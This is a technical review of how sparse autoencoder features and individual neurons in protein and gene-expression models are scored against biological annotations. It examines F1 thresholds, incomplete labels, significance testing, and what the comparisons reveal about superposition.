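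Setlur and colleagues looked for such substructure systematically. For each dictionary feature, they trained a classifier to predict where it fires from 44 measurements of the surrounding 21 residues, mostly of the backbone's shape. They then compared how heavily the classifiers for features with the same InterPro label relied on each measurement, and called two features geometrically distinguishable if their lists of weights had a cosine similarity below 0.5. In layer 4 of ESM-2 8M, 78% of features that shared a label were distinguishable, compared with 59% in layer 2 and 69% in layer 6.

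These percentages are probably weaker evidence than they look. Many of the 44 measurements are correlated, such as curvature over a narrow window and curvature over a wide one, so two classifiers can rely on different measurements while detecting the same shape. The locations where features fire are better evidence. Four features in layer 4 all have the label "Histidine kinase/HSP90-like ATPase domain". In one human protein, the first fires at both ends of a helix-rich region, the second in its middle, the third on the stretches that connect it to the next helix-rich region, and the fourth in that next region. On proteins that activate more than one of these features, Setlur and colleagues report no overlap in where they fire 81% of the time.

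These four features seem to detect four different parts of one ATPase domain, none of which has its own label. A scorer that uses domain-level recall could count them as four detectors of the whole domain. Counting underlying features from matches is also difficult because an SAE may split one concept into several dictionary features, and the F1 score doesn't distinguish such a split from several properties that the network keeps separate.

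### Units broader than their label

A feature can also be broader than the concept it matches. TonB-dependent receptors (TBDRs) are proteins that bacteria use to import nutrients through their outer membrane. Each has a *beta barrel*, a sheet of strands rolled into a tube. Simon and Zou found three dictionary features with similar directions that all matched the TBDR barrel label, with F1 scores of 0.998, 0.793 and 0.611. Only the first is specific to TBDRs, while the other two also respond to beta barrels in other proteins.

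Simon and Zou report high recall for the broader two. If recall is 1, we can work out precision from F1:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{F_1}{2 - F_1}$$

This gives about 0.66 for the second feature and 0.44 for the third. The third therefore fires on more residues outside TBDR barrels than inside them, yet it passes the 0.5 threshold and counts as a match. If there were a label for beta barrels in general, both features would probably score higher on it.

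Even a score of 0.998 doesn't settle what the first feature represents. A language model that saw examples of where the feature fires described it as responding to the loops outside the cell where the receptor binds its cargo. If that is right, the feature covers a smaller region than the label but fires in almost exactly the same proteins. A high F1 with domain-level recall shows that the feature and the label pick out the same proteins, but it shows very little about whether they cover the same region within each protein.

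### What a nested vocabulary does to the score

The Gene Ontology makes this worse, because its terms contain one another. Suppose that a unit fires on exactly the $n$ proteins that have some term. A broader term covers those proteins and others, $N$ in all. For the broader term, the unit has precision 1 and recall $n/N$, so

$$F_1 = \frac{2n}{n + N}$$

and this is above 0.5 whenever $N < 3n$. The same reasoning works for narrower terms, as long as they cover more than a third of the unit's proteins. A unit that fires on 300 proteins therefore matches every term above or below its own that covers between 100 and 900 proteins. That may be half a dozen matches for one property.

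To count distinct concepts, a researcher could keep only the best-scoring term for each unit. They could also give specific terms more weight, as tests of RumiFold on protein function do with an information-weighted F1. A rare, specific term then counts for more than a general one that would be easy to guess. This weighting reduces the credit for broad terms but doesn't remove the duplicates.

The choice of negative examples matters just as much. *ProtSAE* (Liu, Lei and colleagues, 2025) tested dictionary features from the largest ESM-2 model on 15 Gene Ontology terms. For each term, it used 5,000 proteins that have the term and 5,000 unrelated proteins. With this even split, a unit that fires on every protein has precision 0.5 and recall 1, which gives an F1 of 0.67. That unit would pass the 0.5 threshold from InterPLM even though it can't distinguish proteins that have the term from those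 that don't.

Using unrelated proteins as negatives also makes it hard to tell neighbouring terms apart. For "storage vacuole", a compartment in which cells keep reserves, Liu and colleagues found that features for other types of vacuole, the vacuole's membrane and the Golgi apparatus were also strongly relevant. They present these as sensible biological neighbours, which they are. But if the negatives contain few proteins from other vacuoles, a feature for vacuoles in general can score almost as well as a feature for storage vacuoles. A stricter test would use proteins from neighbouring terms as negatives. (ProtSAE also trains part of its dictionary on the labels, so its matches say little about which directions ESM-2 uses by itself.)

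### Alternatives to a thresholded F1

One way to avoid choosing a threshold is to use all of them. As the threshold falls, recall rises and precision usually drops, and the area under the resulting curve (PR-AUC) summarises the whole trade-off. A perfect ranking of residues scores 1, while a random one scores about the share of residues that are positive. F1 has a similar chance level that is easy to overlook. If a share $\pi$ of examples is positive, answering "yes" everywhere gives

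$$F_1 = \frac{2\pi}{1 + \pi}$$

which is 0.02 when 1% are positive and 0.5 when a third are. This probably explains most of the median F1 of about 0.5 that Setlur and colleagues got from shuffled data at the protein level. They chose proteins to cover the whole range of activation strengths, so at a low threshold a large share of the sample counts as active.

PR-AUC also has a drawback for this test. It usually measures recall per residue, so f/7653 would again score poorly. Setlur and colleagues avoid this by reversing the prediction. They treat the residues where a feature fires as the positives and measure how well geometry predicts them, so if a feature fires on two residues per domain, only those two count as positives.

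Enrichment tests are common for models of gene expression, where there is no chain of residues to label. In *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, Kendiukhov (2026) trained SAEs on Geneformer and scGPT, two models that represent a cell by the activity of its genes. For each dictionary feature, he took the 20 genes with the highest average activation and used Fisher's exact test to calculate the probability that 20 random genes would overlap at least as much with a given pathway or Gene Ontology term. In Geneformer, 52% of the features had at least one significant term.

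A feature can pass such a test with very little overlap. Suppose a term covers 100 of 10,000 genes, and four of a feature's top 20 genes have that term. By chance we would expect 0.2, and would see four or more only about once in 25,000 tries. Yet the other 16 genes don't have the term, and the list misses 96 of the term's 100 genes, so F1 is 0.07. The annotated features in Geneformer also averaged about eight significant terms each, which is unsurprising when the terms are nested and several databases describe the same pathways. An annotated feature in Geneformer is therefore much less tied to one concept than a matched feature in InterPLM.

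Enrichment also depends on the background. Zinc-binding residues are mostly cysteines and histidines. Suppose 10% of cysteines bind zinc, but only 0.2% of all residues do. A unit that fires on every cysteine, whether or not it binds zinc, is then enriched 50-fold for zinc binding, but it isn't enriched against a background of cysteines alone. Jedryszek and Crook therefore compare each feature only with residues of the amino acids it fires on most. Four features still showed 6- to 13-fold enrichment for zinc sites among cysteines and histidines, which is good evidence that they respond to more than the amino acid.

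Another of their features fires on the histidine in a short kinase motif, with 114-fold enrichment among histidines. They resampled whole proteins, because residues in the same protein aren't independent, and got a 95% interval of 68 to 178 for the enrichment. The feature found only 9 of the 23 copies of the motif in the data, so a feature can have high enrichment and still have low recall.

### Significant but weak associations

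A permutation test compares a score with the scores that the same procedure gives on shuffled data. Setlur and colleagues shuffled each feature's active positions within each protein 100 times, recomputing the score each time. Shuffling keeps the number of active residues the same but breaks any link with the labels. The *p*-value is roughly the share of shuffles that score at least as high as the real data.

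With 10,240 features, a cut-off of 0.05 would let through about 500 even if none had any real association. Setlur and colleagues therefore applied the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which sorts the *p*-values from smallest to largest and finds the last position $k$ at which

$$p_{(k)} \le 0.05 \times \frac{k}{10{,}240}$$

Every feature up to that position counts as significant, and on average at most about 5% of these should be false discoveries. The cut-off is stricter when fewer features have low *p*-values. With 100 shuffles, the usual formula can't give a *p*-value below 1/101, so no feature could pass unless at least 2,028 passed. Far more did. In layer 4, about 93% of features passed for geometry, and at that rate a feature could pass even if three of its 100 shuffles matched or beat it.

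The associations behind that 93% are less impressive than the percentage itself. A typical feature fires on about 1% of residues, so chance PR-AUC is around 0.01, and the shuffled data had a median of 0.007. A feature can score far above that and still be mostly unpredictable. The following table shows the share of features with a significant link to geometry, and how many of those also reached a useful PR-AUC on 10,000 held-out proteins.

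| Layer of ESM-2 8M | Significant for geometry | Of these, PR-AUC above 0.3 | Of these, PR-AUC above 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 84.4% | 4.9% | 1.6% |
| 4 | 92.8% | 18.3% | 6.1% |
| 6 | 94.5% | 8.1% | 1.6% |

In layer 4, geometry predicts about 17% of all features moderately well and about 6% strongly. Setlur and colleagues say that significance measures only the difference from shuffled data, and they focus on features above 0.3.

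Their other results show how easily an association can reach significance. In layer 4, 79% of features were significantly associated with position in the chain, under rules as crude as "the last five residues" or "the middle third". It is unlikely that so many features represent position. Many of them probably fire slightly more often near one end, and the test is sensitive enough to detect this.

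Shuffling residues one at a time probably adds to this, because it makes chance agreement look less variable than it is. Features often fire on runs of neighbouring residues, and labels cover runs too. A whole run may fall inside a label by luck, but the same number of scattered residues will almost always be partly in and partly out. Sliding the whole activation pattern along the chain would keep the runs intact and give a stricter comparison.

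A count of significant associations would be little help in comparing features with neurons. A neuron has a value at every residue, and over millions of residues even a faint correlation with a common concept would be significant, so most neurons and most dictionary features would probably pass. Requiring an F1 above 0.5 at least demands a fairly strong association, although the chance level for each concept should be reported with it. Jedryszek and Crook score each feature by its F1 minus the F1 from shuffled labels. But they call a feature interpretable if the difference exceeds 0.05, and their best features for Swiss-Prot's functional labels averaged an F1 of only 0.21, so most of those would fall short of InterPLM's threshold of 0.5.

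## What missing and uneven labels do to the test

The scores described so far count every residue without a label as a negative. In most databases, though, a missing label only means that nobody has recorded the property there. There may be no experiment on the protein, a curator may not have reached it, or no automatic rule may cover it. If a unit fires on a real active site that nobody has recorded, the scores count the detection as a false positive.

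Researchers who predict protein functions call this the *open world* problem. In the words of *Phylogenetic Profiling*, a study of one prediction method, "absence of functional annotation is not evidence of absence of function". One response is to train predictors on known positives and unlabelled examples, without any known negatives. *Predicting protein functions using positive-unlabeled ranking with ontology-based priors* takes this approach because few of UniProt's more than 250 million sequences have experimental annotations. Researchers comparing neurons with dictionary features have mostly treated missing labels as negatives, which makes precision look lower than it is.

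### How a perfect detector fails

Suppose that biologists have labelled a share $p$ of a concept's true instances, chosen at random. A perfect detector fires on every true instance and nowhere else. It finds all the labelled ones, so its recall is 1. But only a share $p$ of its detections have a label, so its measured precision is $p$, and

$$F_1 = \frac{2p}{1 + p}$$

This is above 0.5 only if $4p > 1 + p$, which means $p > \tfrac{1}{3}$. If fewer than a third of the true instances have labels, even a perfect detector doesn't count as a match.

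The table shows this for a concept with 100 true instances. It also includes a weaker unit, which fires on all 100 instances but 100 times elsewhere as well.

| Labelled instances | Precision, perfect detector | F1, perfect detector | Precision, weaker unit | F1, weaker unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 60 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.46 |
| 30 | 0.30 | 0.46 | 0.15 | 0.26 |

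With 60 labels the perfect detector still passes, but the weaker unit, which would pass with complete labels, fails. With 30 labels both fail. The 0.5 threshold is therefore stricter for concepts with less complete labels. To pass with 60% of the labels, a unit that finds every instance needs a true precision of 0.56, up from about a third with complete labels. The same calculation works for domain-level recall, provided the unit fires on about as many residues in unlabelled copies of a domain as in labelled ones.

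Jiang, Clark and colleagues (2014), in *The impact of incomplete knowledge on the evaluation of protein function prediction*, work out the reverse calculation, which is how much F1 changes once the missing labels arrive. If a predictor finds the same share $r$ of the new labels as of the old ones, the change is

$$\Delta F_1 = F_1 \, \rho \, \frac{2r - F_1}{2r + F_1 \rho}$$

where $\rho$ is the number of new labels divided by the number of old ones. For the perfect detector with 30 labels, $\rho = 70/30$ and the formula gives an increase of 0.54, which brings its score back to 1.

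The change is much smaller if the predictor does worse on the new labels. For example, a unit that fires on 100 instances and finds 40 of 50 old labels has an F1 of 0.53. If 50 new labels are added, its F1 rises to 0.80 if it finds 40 of them, but only to 0.60 if it finds 20. Jiang and colleagues consider the smaller change more realistic because predictors learn from the old labels. Neurons and dictionary features don't learn from labels, so that reason doesn't apply to them. However, researchers pick the best unit for each concept by its score on the existing labels, which could have a similar effect.

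### Missing labels that dictionary features pointed to

Simon and Zou examined some false positives of well-matched features and found that Swiss-Prot was missing labels. Their clearest case is f/939, which fires on one conserved residue of the Nudix box, a short metal-binding motif in a family of enzymes. All but one of the proteins that strongly activated the feature had the Nudix label. In the exception, the sequence around the activated residue closely resembled the labelled motifs, and InterPro listed a Nudix motif somewhere in the protein. Another feature, f/436, fires along about 80 residues of the peptidase S1 domain, which occurs in many protein-cutting enzymes. It also fired in a protein that lacked this label in Swiss-Prot but had the domain according to InterPro.

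These gaps make almost no difference to the match counts. If one label in 50 is missing, a perfect detector still has an F1 of 0.99. Gaps are also easiest to notice in features with nearly complete labels, because a single unlabelled protein stands out. We can't infer from three worked cases what share of all false positives are really missing labels.

In the third case, feature f/9046 (f/9047 in one of the figures) fires in glycosyltransferases, enzymes that attach sugars to other molecules. Most of the proteins that activate it have only written evidence of this activity and no labelled binding sites. One protein does have labelled sites, for a sugar compound and a magnesium ion, and they lie next to the residues where the feature fires. Simon and Zou used these positions to suggest binding sites in the unlabelled proteins, which they say need further validation. Even with complete labels,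 the feature might not match "binding site", because it fires beside the sites rather than on them.

Reviewers on PREreview, a site for public reviews of preprints, asked why the Nudix protein had no label. Biologists would normally run BLAST, a program that searches for similar sequences, and copy the annotations of the closest relatives. The reviewers asked whether that would have worked here, whether TrEMBL, the automatically annotated part of UniProt, already had the label, and whether the glycosyltransferases were just similar in sequence. InterPro's entry partly answers the first question, since its signatures had already found the motif from the sequence. So f/939 supplied a label that was missing from Swiss-Prot, but it didn't find anything that ordinary sequence methods had missed.

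Dictionary features can carry information where a sequence search finds nothing. Hu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC*, trained a simple classifier on features from a newer protein model with 6 billion parameters to sort enzymes into 161 classes. On 974 enzymes, the sequence search tool BLAST got 80.5% right, and the classifier got 78.9% right using only which features were most active. BLAST found no relative for 123 of the enzymes, but the classifier's top five guesses included the correct class for 62.1% of these. Where BLAST did find a relative, it was right about 92% of the time, so a sequence search would probably be enough for most missing labels.

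The reviewers' question matters a lot for claims of biological discovery but much less for testing superposition. A missing label lowers a unit's precision just as much whether or not BLAST could have supplied it.

### Labels follow research attention

Labels don't go missing at random. *Pathway Analysis Interpretation in the Multi-Omic Era* illustrates how unevenly the Gene Ontology labels genes. The gene for transforming growth factor beta 1 belongs to over 1,000 gene sets, a gene known only by its position on chromosome 6 belongs to two, and 611 protein-coding genes belong to none.

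A few experiments supply a large share of the labels. Schnoes, Ream and colleagues (2013) found in *Biases in the Experimental Annotations of Protein Function* that 0.14% of articles supplied the annotations for 25% of the proteins in their data. Most of these articles report large experiments that test many proteins at once, so a protein may be labeled only for what the experiment measured.

*A longitudinal analysis of function annotations of the human proteome* (Phan, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) found that the imbalance stayed high from 2013 to 2022, as measured by the Gini coefficient, which economists use for income inequality. It also found only a weak correlation between how often papers mention a protein and how much the Gene Ontology records about it. Much of what biologists know therefore never becomes a label, as with the glycosyltransferases.

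Well-studied genes differ biologically from the rest. *Evolutionary and functional constraints structure human gene research visibility* (Eswaran, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) ranked human genes by number of publications and compared the rate of mutations that change an amino acid with the rate of mutations that don't. A low ratio means evolution has conserved the protein. The median ratio was 0.077 for the 500 most-studied genes and 0.131 for genes sampled from below rank 10,000. The less-studied genes also tended to be younger and less active. The groups overlap a good deal, but on average biologists know most about conserved proteins, which also have the clearest sequence patterns for a language model to learn.

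Some kinds of function are also missing more labels than others. Liu and Thomas (2019), in *GO functional similarity clustering depends on similarity measure*, compared human genes with well-studied counterparts in yeast and mice to estimate how many annotations the human genes are missing. The gaps were much larger for processes at the level of the whole organism than for processes inside a cell. Labels also depend on which functions researchers study in each species. According to *Automatic Gene Function Prediction in the 2020’s*, plant researchers often study flowering and responses to stress, while researchers use the worm *C. elegans* to study development.

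Most of this evidence concerns labels on whole genes. For residue labels in Swiss-Prot, the bias toward concepts with a clear signature probably matters more. Labels are likely to be densest for conserved domains with sharp boundaries and patchier for properties that vary gradually along the protein chain.

### When gaps change the comparison with neurons

The test for superposition compares neurons with dictionary features, so missing labels matter if they affect the two unequally. If labels go missing at random, precision falls by the same factor for every unit and recall stays about the same. A unit that scores higher on both measures then stays ahead however many labels are missing.

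Missing labels can change which of two units scores higher when one has better precision and the other has better recall. Suppose that, with complete labels, a dictionary feature has a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.5, while a neuron has a precision of 0.6 and a recall of 0.9. The neuron then has the higher F1 score, 0.72 against 0.64. If only a random 40% of the labels are present, the feature scores higher, 0.42 against 0.38. Even random gaps therefore favour precise units, and dictionary features are more likely to be precise.

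Still, random gaps can't explain why so few neurons match. If a dictionary feature matches a concept, the labels for that concept must be complete enough for a good detector to pass, so a neuron with the same precision and recall would have passed too. For concepts that no unit matches, we can't tell whether the labels are too sparse or the network doesn't represent the concept in any single direction.

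This argument is weaker if the missing labels cluster by protein family. Suppose 100 proteins have some domain, but only the 40 in one well-studied subfamily are labeled with it. A narrow unit fires on exactly those 40, and a broad unit fires on all 100.

| Unit | F1 with existing labels | F1 with complete labels |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow: fires on the 40 labelled proteins | 1.00 | 0.57 |
| Broad: fires on all 100 | 0.57 | 1.00 |

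The existing labels reverse the true ranking. If the subfamily had 30 members instead of 40, the broad unit would score 0.46 and fail to match. Missing labels like these favour dictionary features, because a wide dictionary has room for a larger number of narrow detectors.

The choice of concepts may also favour features over neurons. If neurons mostly track gradual properties, such as how water-repelling a stretch of the chain is, they have little chance to match a list that consists mostly of domains. Step 1 of the argument would then partly reflect what the database contains. The results would still count against the idea that each domain has its own neuron, because the domains are labelled and few neurons match them.

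Studies of function prediction reach different conclusions about how far to trust rankings of prediction methods. In *The impact of incomplete knowledge on evaluation*, Huttenhower, Hibbs and colleagues (2009) used laboratory experiments to test predictions about yeast mitochondria. The methods performed better than the incomplete labels had indicated, but some had been underestimated more than others, so comparisons between them were misleading. Jiang and colleagues agree that missing labels can change accuracy estimates considerably, but conclude from simulations and real data that large evaluations are "almost surprisingly reliable".

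The latest evidence comes from CAFA, a recurring competition in which researchers predict protein functions and then wait for new experiments to test the predictions. *On the state of protein function prediction* (Ramola, De Paolis Kaluza and colleagues, 2026) reports on the fourth round, in which 148 methods made predictions for 46,205 proteins and new annotations accumulated for five years. The methods' rankings were stable over the years in the traditional categories, but less stable for proteins that already had some experimental annotations of the same kind and later gained more. Swiss-Prot proteins often have some labels and lack others, so the less stable category may be the closer comparison. However, the gap between neurons and dictionary features is far larger than the gap between two good prediction methods, so a modest bias should not reverse it.

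A researcher could apply CAFA's design to units directly by scoring neurons and dictionary features on an old release of Swiss-Prot, listing the false positives of each, and counting how many gained the label in a later release. New labels also follow research attention, so this would not measure completeness exactly, but it would show whether gaps in the old labels had lowered the scores of one kind of unit more. A quicker check is to look up a random sample of each group's false positives in InterPro. The sample has to include neurons' false positives, because correcting only the dictionary features' scores would artificially widen the gap between the groups.

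### Features without a label

Simon and Zou report that Swiss-Prot concepts label fewer than 20% of the dictionary features across layers. This seems inconsistent with their count of 2,548 matching features in one layer, which would be 25% of 10,240. The larger figure may count pairs of features and concepts, so that a feature matching two concepts is counted twice. By either figure, most dictionary features match no Swiss-Prot concept.

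An unmatched feature may respond to a real property that the database doesn't label. For example, f/8386 responds to a hexapeptide beta helix, a coil of short strands that appears in proteins with very different functions and has no Swiss-Prot annotation. A feature may also be unmatched because its concept has too few labels, because it fits its label badly, or because the SAE produced a direction that the network doesn't use. An F1 score can't distinguish these cases, so the lack of a match isn't enough to classify a feature as either undiscovered biology or noise.

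Researchers can learn more about unlabelled features by testing whether they affect the rest of the network. In *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, Kendiukhov (2026) did this for 4,065 dictionary features in layer 5 of the gene-expression model Geneformer. He set each feature to zero and measured how much the features in three later layers changed, counting every sufficiently large and consistent change as a connection. The most connected feature had 2,138 connections, compared with an average of 343. Eight of the 20 most connected features, or *hubs*, had no annotation.

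Eight of the 20 hubs (40%) have no annotation. We would expect about nine by chance, because 46.2% of all 4,065 features have none. Kendiukhov presents the 40% as a sign of annotation bias, but the hubs are no less labelled than other features, and his own comparison found that annotation doesn't predict how connected a feature is. Still, a researcher who studied only labelled features would miss these eight hubs. The results also show that many unlabelled directions influence later layers, though removing a large component of the activation vector could have an effect whether or not that component corresponds to a single underlying feature.

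Labels computed from a protein's shape avoid missing records, because every residue in a predicted structure has a curvature and a set of contacts. When Setlur and colleagues combined their geometric labels with InterPro labels, sequence motifs and position in the chain, 86.5% to 94.6% of dictionary features had at least one significant association, depending on the layer. With residue-level InterPro labels alone, 42% to 68% did. But most of the geometric associations are weak.

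Geometric labels can also be used on proteins that no biologist has annotated. Setlur and colleagues tested whether classifiers trained on Swiss-Prot proteins could predict where features fire in 50,000 protein families known only from DNA in environmental samples. For f/8518, which responds to a twisted region rich in beta strands, PR-AUC averaged 0.73 in six of these families, compared with 0.62 in Swiss-Prot. But only 376 features in layer 4, about 4% of the dictionary, had a median PR-AUC above 0.5. Predicted structures are also less reliable for such unfamiliar proteins.

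The drawback of this extra coverage is that a good score doesn't identify a named concept that a researcher could count. Setlur and colleagues fit a separate classifier to each feature, so the score shows only that local shape predicts where that feature fires. To use such scores as evidence about superposition, a researcher would have to train the same kind of classifier on neurons and compare the two.

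Written descriptions are a weaker substitute for labels. Simon and Zou had the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet describe 1,200 random features and then use the descriptions to predict each feature's maximum activation in new proteins. The median correlation with the true values was 0.72. How well a feature matched a Swiss-Prot concept barely correlated with how well its description predicted activation (0.11), so descriptions seem to work for features that the concept list misses.

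However, the prediction concerns only the highest activation in each protein, so a description can score well by naming the right protein family even if it is wrong about where in the protein the feature activates. The language model was also given Swiss-Prot's information about the new proteins, including their names, families and functions. The descriptions therefore depend on what biologists have recorded, and should work less well for poorly studied proteins. Simon and Zou left out features that activated strongly on too few proteins, which may have removed some of the hardest cases.

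It is also easy to get a description for every feature. GPT-5 has described all 16,384 features in the dictionary that Hu and colleagues used. This doesn't show that the features are meaningful, because a language model will describe a direction that mixes unrelated concepts as readily as one that represents a single concept. A more useful measure is how well the descriptions predict activity on new proteins. That measure is relevant to superposition only if neurons go through the same procedure.

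## What comparisons of dictionary features with neurons have found

Only a few researchers have applied the same procedure to both neurons and dictionary features. Of these, Simon and Zou used the most detailed labels, and several later studies of protein models cite their result instead of repeating the comparison.

### The InterPLM counts

Simon and Zou scored every neuron and every dictionary feature in the six layers of ESM-2 8M against their 433 Swiss-Prot concepts.

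| | Neurons | Dictionary features |
|---|---|---|
| Units per layer | 320 | 10,240 |
| Most matches in any one layer | 46 | 2,548 |
| Distinct concepts matched | 15 | 143 |
| Share of the 433 concepts | 3% | 33% |

The features came out ahead in every layer, and the gap disappeared when Simon and Zou shuffled the network's weights before training the SAEs.

They attribute the gap to dictionary features covering more concepts and picking out more specific properties within each one. The second reason seems to matter more, because features match about ten times as many concepts as neurons do, but the highest number of matches in a layer is 55 times as large. If 2,548 matches cover at most 143 concepts, each concept has at least about 18 matches on average. The dictionary also has 32 times as many units as the layer has neurons, so the raw counts would differ a lot even if both kinds of unit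 matched concepts at the same rate.

Simon and Zou's count of 143 biological concepts almost certainly combines all six layers, and their count of 15 for neurons probably does too. Their abstract describes up to 2,548 features per layer that correlate with "up to 143 known biological concepts", which sounds like a count for a single layer, but the appendix's list of concepts that features match in *any* layer has about 143 entries. Features in a single layer may match considerably fewer.

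The same appendix marks the concepts that a neuron also matches. They include the protein kinase, ABC transporter, response regulatory, radical SAM core and F-box domains, as well as disordered regions, which are stretches of protein without a stable shape. Many of these are common, which may be why neurons could match them. Suppose a neuron responds equally strongly to 200 kinases and to ten unrelated families of ten proteins each. Its precision for "protein kinase domain" is about two thirds, so with full recall its F1 is 0.8. Its precision for each small family is about 0.03. A polysemantic neuron can therefore match a concept, and it can match common concepts much more easily than rare ones.

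Simon and Zou infer that protein language models "represent most concepts in superposition". If this means that most concepts have no neuron of their own, it is right for the 143 concepts that match a dictionary feature, since at least 128 of them have no matching neuron in any layer. But about 290 concepts, two thirds of the list, have no matching dictionary feature either, and the comparison provides no evidence that these are in superposition.

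The neurons' low count can't mean that the neurons lack the information, because the SAE gets everything it has from them. The SAE doesn't lose much of it either. Simon and Zou replaced the activation vectors of one layer at a time with the SAE's reconstructions and measured how well ESM-2 still predicted masked residues:

$$\text{loss recovered} = 1 - \frac{L_{\text{reconstruction}} - L_{\text{original}}}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{original}}}$$

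Here $L$ is the prediction loss, and $L_{\text{zero}}$ is the loss after setting the whole layer's output to zero. The SAEs recovered 98.4% in layer 4 and at least 99% in every other layer. Zeroing a layer increases the loss greatly, so high percentages are easier to reach than they sound. Still, neurons and dictionary features seem to encode nearly the same information, and the concepts are much easier to find in the dictionary features.

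*Nature Methods* published a revised version in 2025. According to *From conservation scores to language models*, the revision reports 2,309 matching features, about 9% fewer than the preprint, and the same 46 neurons and 143 concepts. In the revision, Simon and Zou also trained SAEs on the 650-million-parameter ESM-2 and found that this larger model captures "substantially more interpretable concepts" than the small one. This result compares the two networks with each other, so it doesn't show whether the gap between features and neurons grows or shrinks with network size.

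### Descriptions and human ratings

Two other groups compared neurons with dictionary features without relying on InterPLM's scoring rule, and both found the features easier to interpret.

In *Sparse autoencoders uncover biologically interpretable features in protein language model representations*, Gujral, Bafna and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on two kinds of ESM-2 vectors, one for single residues and one for whole proteins. They also trained *transcoders*, a variant that predicts one set of activations from another instead of reconstructing its own input. Many features from the whole-protein vectors were closely associated with Gene Ontology terms, at both general and specific levels of the hierarchy. The group then used the language model Claude to interpret the features. Many corresponded to particular protein families, such as the NAD kinases, or to functions such as methyltransferase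 activity and the sense of smell.

Gujral and colleagues report that dictionary features were more interpretable than ESM-2's neurons for every SAE and transcoder they trained. A lucky choice of dictionary is therefore unlikely to explain the result. However, associations with Gene Ontology terms are weaker evidence about any one feature than matches on specific residues.

In *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology*, Adams, Bai and colleagues (2025) studied the 650-million-parameter ESM-2, whose vectors have 1,280 coordinates. They used SAEs that keep only the $k$ largest activations for each residue and set the rest to zero. When they compared layers, they used 4,096 dictionary features and $k = 64$, so the dictionary was 3.2 times as wide as the vector, compared with 32 times in InterPLM.

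For the version presented at the ICML conference, Adams and colleagues asked human experts to rate dictionary features and neurons without knowing which was which. The experts judged about 80% of the features interpretable, but very few of the neurons.

These ratings avoid one weakness of the InterPLM test, since an expert can recognise a pattern that Swiss-Prot doesn't label. But some of the difference in ratings may come from sparsity itself. A dictionary feature is zero on most residues, whereas a residual-stream neuron usually has some value at every residue. An expert who sees a few bright spots on an otherwise blank protein may well guess which kind of unit it is, and a sparse pattern is also easier to describe. I would be surprised if sparsity explained all of the difference, but we can't tell from these ratings how much it explains.

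Adams and colleagues also measured how many features are specific to one protein family. Using Swiss-Prot proteins clustered at 30% sequence identity, they tested how well each feature identified members of an InterPro family, and called it family-specific if its F1 exceeded 0.7 at some threshold. One such feature fires strongly on the central helix of beta-lactamases, enzymes that break down antibiotics, and only weakly on similar helices in other proteins. Other features are general, such as one that responds to disordered regions in many families.

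The number of family-specific features peaked in the early-to-middle layers. It also increased with a wider SAE dictionary or a smaller $k$. Researchers choose both of these settings, so the number of family-specific features isn't a fixed property of ESM-2.

### Reading all the neurons at once

Adams and colleagues also compared the full set of neurons with the full set of dictionary features by training *linear probes*, which predict a property from a weighted sum of all the units. They trained the probes to predict whether each residue lies in a helix, a strand or neither; where in the cell a protein ends up; how much heat it withstands; and whether hamster cells used in drug manufacturing can produce it.

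Probes on neurons did about as well as probes on dictionary features across layers, except at predicting helices and strands, where the features did better in most layers. A modest advantage isn't surprising, because a probe on the features has more inputs and the SAE computes those inputs with a nonlinear step.

A little arithmetic shows how neurons can do so badly one at a time and so well together. Suppose ESM-2 marks a concept by adding $t v$ to the activation vector, where $v$ is a direction of length 1 spread evenly over the 1,280 coordinates. Each neuron then changes by

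$$\frac{t}{\sqrt{1280}} \approx 0.028\,t$$

Suppose also that everything else in the vector makes each neuron vary independently with standard deviation $\sigma$. The weighted sum $v \cdot x$ changes by $t$, but its standard deviation is still $\sigma$, so the change is 36 times as large relative to the standard deviation as it is in any single neuron. With $t = 4\sigma$, a cut-off halfway between the two cases classifies about 98% of residues correctly. Each neuron changes by only $\sigma/9$, so none would come close to matching the concept. This could happen in a network that represents no more than 1,280 features, or even just one.

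Probes on dictionary features have a practical advantage: a researcher can see which features they rely on. When a probe predicts whether a protein is in the cell nucleus, the most important features fire on the short signals that direct proteins there. When a probe predicts helices from layer 4, the most important feature fires on proline, an amino acid that often sits at the end of a helix. Adams and colleagues conclude that early layers don't yet have a general helix feature. A feature can therefore help predict a label without representing the labelled property.

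*LAMBDA*, a benchmark for finding prophages (viral DNA that has become part of a bacterial genome), compares one dictionary feature with a trained classifier. The feature, f/19746, comes from Evo 2, a large DNA model whose developers had linked the feature to prophages. Across the test genomes, its predictions reached an average Matthews correlation coefficient of 0.636, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. A neural network classifier based on Evo 2 reached 0.680, so the single feature carries much of the information about prophages that a trained classifier can extract.

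Results vary a good deal between genomes, however, which the average doesn't show. In some genomes f/19746 fires cleanly on prophages, while in others it produces background noise or fires mainly outside them. The benchmark also doesn't compare the feature with Evo 2's best single neuron, the baseline that would matter for superposition.

### Larger protein models

Parsan and colleagues applied InterPLM's scoring to two sizes of ESM-2, with 8 million and 3 billion parameters. They trained two kinds of SAE, each with 20,480 dictionary features. A TopK SAE limits how many features can be active for each residue, in this case to 100. A Matryoshka SAE also trains nested parts of the dictionary to reconstruct the vector on their own, which pushes the first features to represent broad properties and leaves details to later ones.

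| Network | SAE | Concepts matched, of 476 | Feature-concept pairs above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESM-2 3B | Matryoshka | 233 | 2,677 |
| ESM-2 3B | TopK | 233 | 2,461 |
| ESM-2 8M | Matryoshka | 72 | 287 |
| ESM-2 8M | TopK | 95 | 844 |

The 3B model's dictionary features match the concepts much better than the 8M model's. For about 400 of the concepts, the 3B model's best feature has a higher F1 than the 8M model's, by 0.25 on average. The median concept has a best F1 of around 0.4 in the 3B model but below 0.1 in the 8M model, so for over half the concepts, none of the 8M model's 20,480 dictionary features reaches an F1 of 0.1.

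This affects how to interpret the InterPLM result, which comes from the 8M model. A neuron can't match a concept that the network doesn't represent, so for many of the 433 concepts, the neurons' failure may not be evidence of how the network stores information. Comparing features with neurons on the 3B model would be more informative because there are more concepts to find. Parsan and colleagues compared network sizes and kinds of SAE, but not features with neurons. They cited Simon and Zou for the claim that most concepts are in superposition.

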